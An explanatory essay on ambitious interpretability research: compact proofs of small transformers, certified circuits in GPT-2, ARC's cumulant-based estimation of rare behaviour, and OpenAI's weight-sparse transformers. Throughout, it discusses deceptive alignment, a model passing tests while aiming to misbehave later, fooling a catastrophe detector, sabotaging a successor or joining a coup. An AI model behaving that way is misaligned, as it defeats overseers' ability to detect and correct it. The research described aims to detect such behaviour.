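# What ambitious interpretability research yields even if proof-grade understanding never arrives

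## What proof-grade understanding of a neural network is, and why it may never arrive

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's weights and internal activations produce its outputs. Some researchers in the field aim for proof-grade understanding, an explanation of a network complete enough to support a formal guarantee about its behaviour on all inputs in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. They have come close to this for toy networks, but many of them doubt that anyone will manage it for the largest models. If nobody does, whether the work was worth doing will depend on its by-products, meaning useful results that do not require reaching that goal, and on what else the researchers could have done with their time.

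The demand for guarantees comes from the limits of testing. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, and a test of its outputs shows only what it did on that test. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Safety researchers worry in particular about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and testing because it aims to behave differently later. We would expect such a model to test well, so good results are weak evidence against deceptive alignment.

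### What researchers look at inside a network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input on the way to an output. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, attention heads carry information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position.

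Early researchers tried to interpret single neurons, but found that one neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. Most researchers now look for features, which are patterns in the activations that track a concept and change the model's behaviour when altered. These patterns are often directions in a high-dimensional space. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour.

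Three tools come up throughout the debate. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to test whether they encode a property, such as a word's part of speech. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of candidate features, each ideally with a single meaning. Barez and colleagues warn that many of these features may be illusory or play no causal role. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to push the model towards a behaviour, such as refusing a request. Finding a direction that induces refusal does not show that the model represents refusal only there.

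### Four levels of rigour

Explanations of a network differ in how much they entitle anyone to say about inputs outside the test set.

The loosest kind of explanation is the illustrative circuit. A researcher inspects weights or attention patterns, usually on a handful of inputs, and describes an algorithm that would account for them. The algorithm is only a hypothesis about untested inputs, since another algorithm may fit the same observations. For example, two teams studied small networks of the same design that learn to combine the members of a mathematical group (a set with a rule for combining any two members, such as the possible ways of shuffling five cards), and they published different algorithms for the task. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later found structure that both teams had overlooked, and blamed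 the disagreement on the lack of rigorous ways to evaluate an explanation.

Testing a circuit by intervention is stricter. The researcher overwrites the activations of everything outside the circuit, a practice known as patching, and checks whether the circuit alone still reproduces the model's behaviour. A circuit that passes supports a causal claim about the tested inputs and a statistical expectation about other inputs from the same source. It can still fail on inputs very close to those it passed on. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) reports that, for circuits found in image models by sampling-based methods, even infinitesimal changes to the input broke the match between circuit and full network. An unidentified pathway may also contribute to the behaviour.

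A heuristic explanation is an argument that assumes parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a structure that links them. It gives a best estimate for the whole set of inputs, sampled or not, which can be revised when someone finds more structure.

A proof gives a bound that no later discovery can overturn. The bound holds for every input in the stated set, even if the researcher has misunderstood the network, because a wrong explanation makes the bound weak, not false. However, researchers must first state the property formally, which is easy for "returns the largest number" and hard for "does not deceive its users". A proof that a model is right on at least 95 per cent of inputs also permits failure on the other 5 per cent. Deceptive alignment is a worry about rare inputs, so a guarantee about average accuracy would have to be extremely tight to be relevant to it.

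### Compact proofs and the max-of-k study

Researchers can prove things about a small network by running it on every input. A compact proof is a formal proof that uses a model's structure to bound its performance in far fewer steps than checking every input would take. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether mechanistic interpretability could identify that structure in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Most earlier verification work had proved local claims, such as that small changes to one image leave its label unchanged, and had relied on the network's architecture rather than on what the network had learned. Gross and colleagues wanted to bound one specific network's accuracy over all its possible inputs.

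They chose about the simplest task available, max-of-k, in which the network reads k whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. In the main experiment k was 4, so there were 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The network was a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The team trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and on average they answered 99.92 per cent of inputs correctly.

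In the trained networks, the attention head gives each number in the list a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for every step up in size, so the largest number gets the most weight. The head then copies that number to the output. A separate path carries the last number in the list straight to the output, but it has almost no effect on the result.

Each proof in the study combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program, C, reads the weights of a network M and returns a number. The argument, which the researchers write once, shows that C(M) ≤ accuracy(M) for every network of this design. Running C on a trained network and recording the steps then proves a lower bound on that network's accuracy, and the length of the record serves as the length of the proof.

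The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof very long. The trivial proof requires no work but shows only that accuracy cannot fall below 0 per cent. The interesting proofs lie between these extremes. The "cubic" proof uses the fact that if a one-layer attention network is right on certain simplified lists, it is also right on the full list from which they derive. Each simplified list contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, rather than the fourth power as in brute force.

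Another 100 "sub-cubic" strategies give even shorter proofs. They replace parts of the network with simple approximations drawn from the mechanistic explanation, then assume the worst case for what the approximations leave out. The team ran all 102 strategies, including brute force and the cubic proof, on all 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations (approx.) | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
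| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" step | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |
| Trivial | none | 0% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it certifies is less than five percentage points lower. The bound falls quickly as computation is reduced further. The fourth row shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the quantity to bound is a sum, f(x, y) + g(y, z), and the prover can only consider two variables at a time. The low-compute method minimizes f and g separately and adds the results. But the two minima may occur at different values of y, which is impossible in the network. The mean+diff step moves the average of g over z into the first term, so that most of the dependence on y is in that term. This rearrangement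 doubles the accuracy that the proof can certify without changing the network.

Understanding the networks helped measurably. Gross and colleagues counted the free numbers that each proof leaves unexplained, and the count dropped from about a billion for brute force to about 16,000 for the cubic proof. Some of their proof strategies treat the attention pattern as depending only on the size of the number attended to. At the same proof length, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks where that simplification was more accurate. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, since the clearest of these trends explains about 41 per cent of the variation. They concede that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

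The method also works on larger sets of inputs. The team reran it on 604 more networks that handle longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof certified an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes. So a proof can cover far more inputs than anyone could test one by one, if somebody understands the network well enough. However, all of these networks had a single layer and a single attention head.

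### What later work has added

In one of two follow-up studies that appeared within the year, Wu and colleagues turned their account of the group networks into proofs. For networks that combine permutations of five objects, their proof ran only three times faster than brute force, and it certified at least 95 per cent accuracy for only 45 per cent of the networks they trained. But they got no useful bound when they tried to build proofs from the two earlier explanations alone, which shows that a proof can separate a more complete explanation from less complete ones after informal argument has failed to do so.

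In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks with an MLP, the component that the max-of-k networks lacked. These networks add two numbers modulo 59, as a clock adds hours modulo 12. Previous researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs and had confirmed the link between them by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. From this they derived a limit on the error that can be computed in time proportional to the size of the MLP, without trying every input. The limit was between 0.48 and 0.70 of the quantity that the MLP computes, where a limit of 1 would be uninformative. The true error was between 0.03 and 0.05. The provable limit was 10 to 16 times looser than the true error, even though this was a one-layer network whose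 algorithm the researchers could write down as a formula. They attribute the gap to what they still do not understand about how the rectangles' errors cancel.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers took the idea in other directions. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical treatment of the field, presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, however it was produced, on accuracy and simplicity. Separately, other researchers have used neural-network verification to prove claims about larger networks, though these claims are much narrower. Hadad and colleagues join a copy of a circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, then use an existing verifier to bound how far the two outputs can differ anywhere in a small region around each chosen image. Within those regions, this removes the fragility they found in sampled circuits.

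In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) re-examined two attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. An earlier study had identified both heads as detectors of repeated words. The team built 60 sentences that each repeat a name. On the unaltered sentences, one head behaved as described in all 60 cases and the other in 36. The team then allowed the numbers that encode the words to shift by up to 0.0005 and tried to prove that each head's attention would stay on the same word. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for the first head and on one for the second.

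That is a useful correction to a published finding about a real language model, but it is far from a guarantee about the model's behaviour. By the team's calibration, shifts two to four times as large as that one cover only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest change of word, so the certified neighbourhood of a sentence contains no other sentence. For layers beyond the first, the bounds rest partly on an error term that the team estimates by sampling and then multiplies by a safety factor. Computing time also climbs quickly. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, each sample took about 45 minutes, and the method certified 41.1 per cent of cases, while a search for counterexamples suggests that up to 90.9 per cent might hold.

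### Why the proofs do not scale

Proving things about a neural network is hard partly because a proof must account for interactions that have nothing to do with how the network does its job. In an image model, for example, a neuron that detects curves may feed a later neuron that also detects curves. The weights between them seem to explain the later neuron's behavior, but proving anything about it requires ruling out interference from every other neuron, including some "anti-curve detector" that cancels the signal. Researchers who read circuits informally assume that no such neuron exists unless somebody finds one, while a proof requires checking for it, and a large network has a vast number of such possibilities to check.

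Each interaction that the prover cannot compute exactly becomes an error term, and the proof has to allow for its worst value. The sum of these worst values can far exceed the actual total error, because real errors partly cancel. If a hundred error terms each have size 1 and unrelated signs, their sum will typically be around 10, but without information about the signs, the proof has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues found this problem within a single attention head. The attention pattern is the product of several matrices, and a very simple approximation of the product has only a small error. When they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound on accuracy became trivial. Some of their strategies certify an accuracy of about 0.0003 per cent for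 networks that are almost always right. Depth would presumably widen the gap. If a tenfold gap like the one Yip and colleagues found in one MLP multiplied from layer to layer, it would reach a factor of a million after six layers, and large language models have many more.

It would help to prove that the leftover terms are unrelated, so that they mostly cancel, but a lack of structure is very hard to prove. Mathematicians expect the digits of π to behave like random digits, each appearing a tenth of the time in the long run, but nobody has been able to prove it. The same is true of the outputs of certain cryptographic functions. A trained network contains many small numbers that look like noise and probably are, but there may be no short proof of this.

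The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, funded the max-of-k study but drew the pessimistic conclusion early. Its post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published with the paper in 2024, called provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". ARC valued the study as a step towards alternatives, chiefly the heuristic explanations it was already developing. It considers the notion of proof itself too strict for such networks.

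Gross and colleagues instead treat scaling as an open question and argue that the obstacles to proof are obstacles to understanding, because when they could not shorten a proof, there was usually a component they could not explain. Better interpretability would then bring better proofs. But they also suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, better interpretability will not improve the proofs in those cases. The experiments so far cannot settle the question, since all the global proofs concern one-layer networks, but the bounds are already so loose at that size that ARC's reading is more likely.

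One case for continuing the work anyway is a portfolio argument. Nobody knows which approach to AI safety will succeed or how much time remains to find out, so the field should spread its researchers over several approaches, including some that will probably fail. According to this argument, ambitious interpretability should be one of them because success would be very valuable, and even a failed attempt would produce useful by-products.

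## The case for worst-case theory: estimating behaviour from the weights

ARC gave up on proofs for large networks, but it still cares about the worst case. It wants to use a model's weights to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic, even if the model is deceptively aligned, and to do so at least as accurately as testing would.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also doesn't need a person to understand the explanation behind the estimate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes explanations written in a formal language, which might be as long as the network itself and just as hard to read. An algorithm would use the explanation to compute the estimate. Most interpretability researchers want people to understand part of a network, whereas ARC wants to explain the whole network, even if only an algorithm can use the explanation.

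### Presuming independence

Heuristic explanations assume that things are unrelated until someone finds a link. ARC calls this assumption the presumption of independence. It set out the idea in a 2022 paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, but mathematicians have long reasoned this way about questions they cannot settle by proof.

Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, are a good example. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about 0.52 per cent of the time. But n + 2 is odd whenever n is odd, which doubles the estimate to 1.05 per cent. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it by a quarter, to 0.79 per cent, and accounting for divisibility by larger primes lowers it to about 0.69 per cent. That figure agrees well with actual counts, although nobody has even proved that there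 are infinitely many twin primes.

In a network, someone might likewise assume that two neurons are unrelated, then revise the estimate after noticing that both receive the same input. ARC accepts that these estimates can be badly wrong. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), in which an ARC researcher speaks only for himself, argues that when a heuristic estimate fails, some more sophisticated argument must account for the failure. The estimator could then use that argument to correct its estimate. The belief that such an argument exists, which ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, is a conjecture, and the rest of the agenda depends on it.

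### From estimates to training

The same post describes how ARC hopes to use such estimates to align a powerful model. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as it enters the weights. They would convert that structure into advice for an estimator, which would also receive a description of the inputs the model will encounter. The estimator would then estimate the probability that the model causes a catastrophe, such as taking part in a coup or sabotaging the training of its successor. Finally, the researchers would train the model to make that probability acceptably small.

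A more familiar plan is to build a detector that labels outputs as catastrophic or not, search for inputs that trigger it, and train the model not to respond that way. But random testing takes far too long if catastrophes are rare. In an example from ARC, the detector fires only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one in a million inputs. If we know from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, we can estimate their three probabilities separately with about three million samples, then multiply them to get a 10⁻¹⁸ probability of catastrophe. Seeing all three conditions hold together even once would take around 10¹⁸ samples.

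Most of the pipeline does not exist yet. ARC has estimators for some simple kinds of network, but it has no method for turning structure into advice. Its best guess is that advice will take the form of compression. For example, a short program containing the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed would in principle determine every weight of AlphaZero, a network that learned to play from scratch. Running that program would take as long as training did, so useful advice might also include longer programs that run faster. The post describes many of these ideas as half-baked and says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It adds that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

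### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and we roughly estimate from its structure that its average output is 0. We then run it on 100 inputs, and it returns 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimate would use 1 for those 100 inputs and keep the average of 0 for the rest, which gives 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001.

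ARC argues that if the network really does always return 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator should return 1 only when it has that explanation. Withholding the right answer until then looks perverse, but the rule makes more sense for a model that may be deceptively aligned, because its good answers are weak evidence. The rule also applies to the model's parts, so a correlation between two neurons in a sample doesn't count as evidence that they are correlated elsewhere.

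The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always keep up with random sampling. If we average a network's output over 1/ε² random inputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. The principle claims that for every architecture M there is an estimator G that does at least as well in roughly the same time. For any weights θ, there should be an explanation π, not much longer than the weights, with which G satisfies

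E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

Here c is the part of the input that specifies which question we are asking, and x is the part we average over. ARC added c because, if there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could just be the answer. A short explanation cannot contain the answers for every possible c, so it has to describe something more general about the network.

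ARC supports the conjecture with an example of a circuit that takes 100-bit inputs and returns 0 or 1. A simple argument gives an estimate of 50 per cent for how often it returns 1, but the true figure is 49 per cent. About 10,000 samples would be enough to detect the difference. A gap that large over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs must have a reason other than chance. Perhaps several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, and the explanation can include this. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to return 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation would then identify those bits, and the estimator would run the circuit on each combination. The estimator may run the circuit as long as it does not generalize from the cases it has run to the others.

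In the second case, the estimator might have time to check only 512 of the 1,024 combinations, which would make it just slightly more accurate than sampling. ARC therefore aims to match sampling in general, though it expects to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

The principle would be of little use if nobody could find the explanation, so ARC also conjectures that every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm. This would run alongside training, use a similar amount of compute, and build up the explanation as the weights change. If so, making a model safe this way would roughly double the compute needed to train it, an increase ARC considers small. Both conjectures remain partly informal because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

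### Cumulant propagation

The simplest case, a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), shows why anyone would expect to do better than sampling. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 100 random samples estimates this average with a standard error of about 0.058. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 would take about 340,000 samples.

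The average output is harder to estimate in the next layer, where a unit might subtract the output of one of these units from that of another, with independent inputs, and pass the difference through another ReLU. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.68. If we treat it as normally distributed, we get an average final output of 0.329. The true average is lower, at 0.282, because the difference isn't normally distributed (for example, it is exactly 0 a quarter of the time).

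Cumulants are numbers that describe such departures. The first cumulant of a quantity is its mean and the second is its variance or, for two quantities, their covariance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and higher ones describe finer features. For a normal distribution, all cumulants from the third onwards are zero. In the example above, correcting for the fourth cumulant moves the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313, about a third of the way to the truth. Tracking covariance also helps, for example when both units read the same input. The difference is then always 0, and an estimator that tracks covariance correctly calculates its variance as 0.

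Cumulant propagation applies this idea to a whole network. It starts with the cumulants of the input distribution and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's. ARC classes the method as a deduction–projection estimator, a term it explains in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. Such an estimator carries out one step of a calculation exactly, then simplifies the result to keep it from growing out of control. Here, the multiplication by the weights is exact, apart from errors carried over from earlier layers. The algorithm then simplifies at the ReLU by replacing the function with a polynomial approximation and dropping the smaller terms. This gives an estimate of the network's average output without running the network.

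Wide networks suit this method because each neuron adds up many small contributions, and such sums are usually close to normally distributed. The higher cumulants are then small, so a few cumulants are enough to approximate the distribution.

### What ARC showed for random networks

ARC's main evidence comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026). The paper studies how to estimate an MLP's average output over normally distributed inputs, given its weights. The weights are random, as they are before training.

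For a network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling to within an error of about ε takes time proportional to n²/ε², because it needs 1/ε² runs of about n² operations per layer. The team proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and applies when the required accuracy is high enough (ε² at most about 1/n²). The result is an average over random weights, so it doesn't cover every network of this design.

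The algorithm saves compute through the way it stores the cumulants. In a network of width 256, the third cumulants form a table of 256³, or about 16.8 million, numbers. The team found a factorized form that is smaller by a factor of n and can be maintained through each step of the calculation. Without it, the algorithm would only match sampling. Cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once also need special treatment, because a neuron's variance is much larger than its typical covariance with another neuron. When the team removed this and a related refinement, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

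They tested the algorithm on ReLU networks, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the right answer. At width 256 with 4 hidden layers, their best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was around 1,000-fold with 2 hidden layers, but with 8 the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

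#### Rare events

Low-probability estimation means estimating how often a network does something so rare that random testing is unlikely to find it. This is closer to ARC's real concern than average output is, since a catastrophe should be rare. To test it, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that they were estimating the probability that a neuron's input exceeds 3. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as it takes to run the network on 5,695 samples.

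If an event has a probability of about 1.8 in a million, we would miss it about 99 times out of 100 with 5,695 samples and estimate its probability as zero. The other time, we would see it once and overestimate its probability a hundredfold. For events this rare, the algorithm's typical error was under 30 per cent. It beat sampling and the other methods tested down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695. However, the inputs came from a known distribution and the weights were random, so nothing in the network concealed the event.

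#### Training on estimates

The estimates are differentiable, meaning one can calculate how a small change to each weight would alter them. One can therefore train a network on an estimate of its error instead of on examples. The team trained a network 8 neurons wide this way to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide. It worked, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. They suggest this may be because the algorithm is reliable only for random networks, and a network stops being random as it trains.

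Mechanistic training could teach a model to avoid an event that never occurred during training. Ordinary training adjusts a model only in response to the examples sampled, so it may not correct for a disaster that happens once in a billion inputs. Training against an estimate that includes the disaster's probability would push the model to avoid it. Nobody has yet trained a model to avoid a rare event in this way.

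#### Limits of the result

The algorithm works less well on deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that when it tracks cumulants up to order K, its error grows no faster than (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is their width. If so, doubling the depth with K = 3 could multiply the error by eight, unless the width also doubled. They do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep networks, or on narrow ones when the required accuracy is very high.

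The savings are also measured in arithmetic operations rather than time. On actual hardware the algorithm is often slower than sampling, which ARC says is because it hasn't seriously tried to optimize the code.

The most important limit is that the weights are random. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so an algorithm that handles random networks and can update its explanation after each training step would handle trained ones too. ARC expects the updating to be much harder. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track.

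There is still a reasonable case for starting with random networks. Trained networks contain a lot of apparent noise, and researchers who can't account for it will struggle to tell whether an explanation of a trained network has left out anything important. But an algorithm could handle noise perfectly without explaining anything that training adds, including any deception.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

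In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests, invited the public to improve on the algorithm. Contestants in the White-Box Estimation Challenge receive the weights of random ReLU networks and estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer. Lower error and less computation both improve the score. In both prize rounds, the computing budget is enough to run each network on roughly 65,000 inputs. Contestants may use sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it.

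That expectation has held for some network shapes but not others. In the warm-up round, on networks 256 neurons wide with 8 hidden layers, variants of cumulant propagation appeared to do best. The organisers raised the number of layers to 32 for Phase 1, and the leading methods were mostly variants of sampling. For Phase 2, they widened the networks to 1,024 neurons and reduced the layers to 16 to make cumulant methods more competitive (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

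AIcrowd set 17 October 2026 as the deadline for Phase 2 and was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on new networks when Phase 2 opened. The evidence so far therefore comes from the public leaderboard and contestants' write-ups. One of these, *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, compares a sampling-free estimator with plain random sampling on networks of different shapes. The table gives the estimator's squared error divided by that of sampling with the same amount of computation, so the estimator is more accurate where the figure is below 1.

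| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

At the Phase 1 shape the two methods performed about equally well. But the best Phase 1 entries improved on plain random sampling by spreading their inputs very evenly over the space of possible inputs, which gives a more accurate average from the same number of runs. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an unofficial survey of the entries, describes a cumulant method that cut the error of ARC's third-order algorithm by 77 per cent but was still about eight times less accurate than evenly spread sampling on the same networks. The team behind the cumulant method also combined the two approaches, using a cumulant-style estimate of an early layer to correct the sampled average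 at the last one, which lowered the error by about 18 per cent.

The shape of the Phase 2 networks seems to have reversed the order of the two methods. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo, a contestant ranked about tenth in September, reports that cumulant methods score about 200 times better than pure sampling there. The organisers changed the networks to help cumulant methods, so this result supports those methods less than it seems to. But large language models are also wide relative to their depth. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so its shape is much closer to that of the Phase 2 networks than the Phase 1 networks.

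Better scores do not always bring better understanding. The contestant 504aldo, who had a language model write all the code, roughly halved the error by replacing a computationally intensive part of the fourth-cumulant calculation with a single fitted number per layer, but does not know why this works. ARC seems to have anticipated the problem. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, it offers separate prizes for ideas and says it is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code written by language models.

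### Objections to the agenda

#### Real data

ARC's results assume inputs from a distribution that one can write down, but a chatbot's inputs come from the world. In a 2025 series of posts on obstacles in ARC's agenda, David Matolcsi objected that real data contain regularities that no formal argument predicts. If a model does well because it has learned these regularities, an explanation of its success would have to include facts about the world that can't be deduced from the weights.

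ARC replies by treating the model and the world differently. Nobody can deduce how often users ask for homework help or relationship advice, so researchers should measure it. Training has optimized the model's weights to look good to us, and perhaps to fool us, but nothing has optimized the world in that way. Researchers can therefore use sampling to learn about the data, as long as they analyze the model mechanistically.

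This works in simple cases. If we know that the inputs are normally distributed with a known variance, we can use samples to estimate their mean, then calculate the model's average output over the resulting distribution. This is more accurate than averaging the model's outputs on the same samples. But nobody has a comparable description of the text that people send to a chatbot, and ARC has spent very little time on the problem. The reply is also less convincing when people choose inputs to make the model misbehave, because past data may then be a poor guide to the inputs the model will receive.

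#### Obfuscated weights

Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what the program outputs. Someone could in principle do the same to a neural network. If so, no method that starts from the finished weights can work in every case.

ARC accepts this, which is why its plan is to watch training. An observer who records each piece of structure as it appears would not have to recover it later from obfuscated weights. The plan answers the objection in principle, but it limits who could use the method. A developer could monitor its own training runs, but an outside auditor who received only the finished weights would still have to recover the structure from them. The plan also relies on the conjecture that a suitable explaining algorithm exists for every training algorithm, including one that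 produces obfuscated weights.

#### Defining a catastrophe

An estimator needs a precise definition of what it is estimating. Developers could build a catastrophe detector out of other AI models, but a model smarter than the detector might find ways to fool it. The pipeline would then accurately estimate the wrong quantity, and training would teach the model to get past the detector. ARC hopes mechanistic anomaly detection could help by flagging outputs produced by an unusual internal mechanism, but that work is mostly on hold. The *Mike's-Eye View* describes the question of what to align a model to as the most neglected part of the agenda.

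### What would remain if the work stopped now

If ARC stopped today, it would leave behind a better way to estimate rare events in wide random networks, along with public code. Researchers outside AI safety were already passing means and covariances through networks to see how uncertainty in the inputs affects the output, and Wu and colleagues extended these methods to higher cumulants. ARC says it found the details that made this work only because it was trying to beat sampling. This is some evidence that the ambitious programme produced something that more practical work would not have, although the closest earlier methods were developed independently of it.

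The demonstration that training on estimates works at a very small scale would also remain, and others could use the idea if someone found a good estimator for trained networks. ARC would also leave a well-defined problem with a numerical score, which more than a hundred teams were working on by September 2026. Neither the estimator nor the training method can yet predict how a deployed model will behave, because both are reliable only for networks that have not learned anything.

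## The case for full reverse-engineering without proofs

Unlike ARC, some researchers start with trained networks and want people to understand them completely. They accept experiments in place of proofs. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends this approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay in which he speaks only for himself.

Gao was responding to the field's shift towards methods expected to produce results sooner. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders, now thinks its most ambitious vision is "probably dead", according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Nanda.

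### Why aim for full understanding

Gao argues that understanding a model can help distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour. For example, a deceptively aligned model could pass every test that an honest one passes. He compares the problem to debugging a program. A programmer can add lines that print a few values, but each run reveals little, and the picture that builds up may be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer pause the program and look inside, which often shows that several assumptions were wrong at once.

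Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from today's, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to them. If developers know why a safety method works, they can judge in advance whether it will work on a new system. If they only know that it has worked so far, they are like someone who fixes broken software by changing settings until the problem goes away. Gao thinks many practical methods will certainly fail at some point, and that their users are hoping the methods will last long enough.

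### Measuring progress

Gao admits that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but he thinks researchers can still measure progress towards it.

Suppose a researcher claims that a neuron is active on words inside quotation marks. One way to test this explanation is to have another person or model predict the neuron's activations from that description alone, then replace the real activations with the predicted ones. If the network performs as well as before, the description has captured everything about the neuron that the network uses, including how strongly the neuron responds, if that matters to the rest of the network.

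Researchers can test whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour by patching everything outside it, and whether it is necessary by disabling only the circuit and checking that the behaviour breaks down. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. If researchers claim that a component is irrelevant, giving it any value it takes elsewhere in the training data must not harm performance. If they claim that two values of a component mean the same thing, swapping them must not harm performance either.

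According to Gao, every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics researchers can devise. He sees this as room for improvement and wants the field to adopt stricter metrics step by step. But it also means that all the evidence of progress comes from weaker tests, and better scores on those may not lead to any score above zero on the strong ones. Gao also thinks few researchers want to write a paper that adopts a stricter test, because the resulting circuits may look no more impressive than earlier ones.

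### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Gao's main evidence of progress is a project he and his OpenAI colleagues had published a month earlier. It deals with superposition, a suspected reason why single neurons are so hard to interpret. The idea is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described superposition as the challenge his team was trying to resolve first.

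Most researchers try to untangle superposition after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead tried to limit it during training. They trained transformers, most with eight layers, to predict Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest networks. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero. Each neuron in such a network has only a few connections, which makes it harder for a concept to be spread over many neurons.

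#### Finding and testing a circuit

The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the channels that all layers share. An algorithm then learned which nodes to switch off, trying to keep both the number of remaining nodes and the error on the task low. They aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

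Turning a node off means freezing it at its average value over the training data, a method called mean ablation. The circuits were sufficient, because the network still did each task with every node outside that task's circuit frozen. Freezing only the circuit's nodes sharply reduced performance on the task, so the circuits were also necessary.

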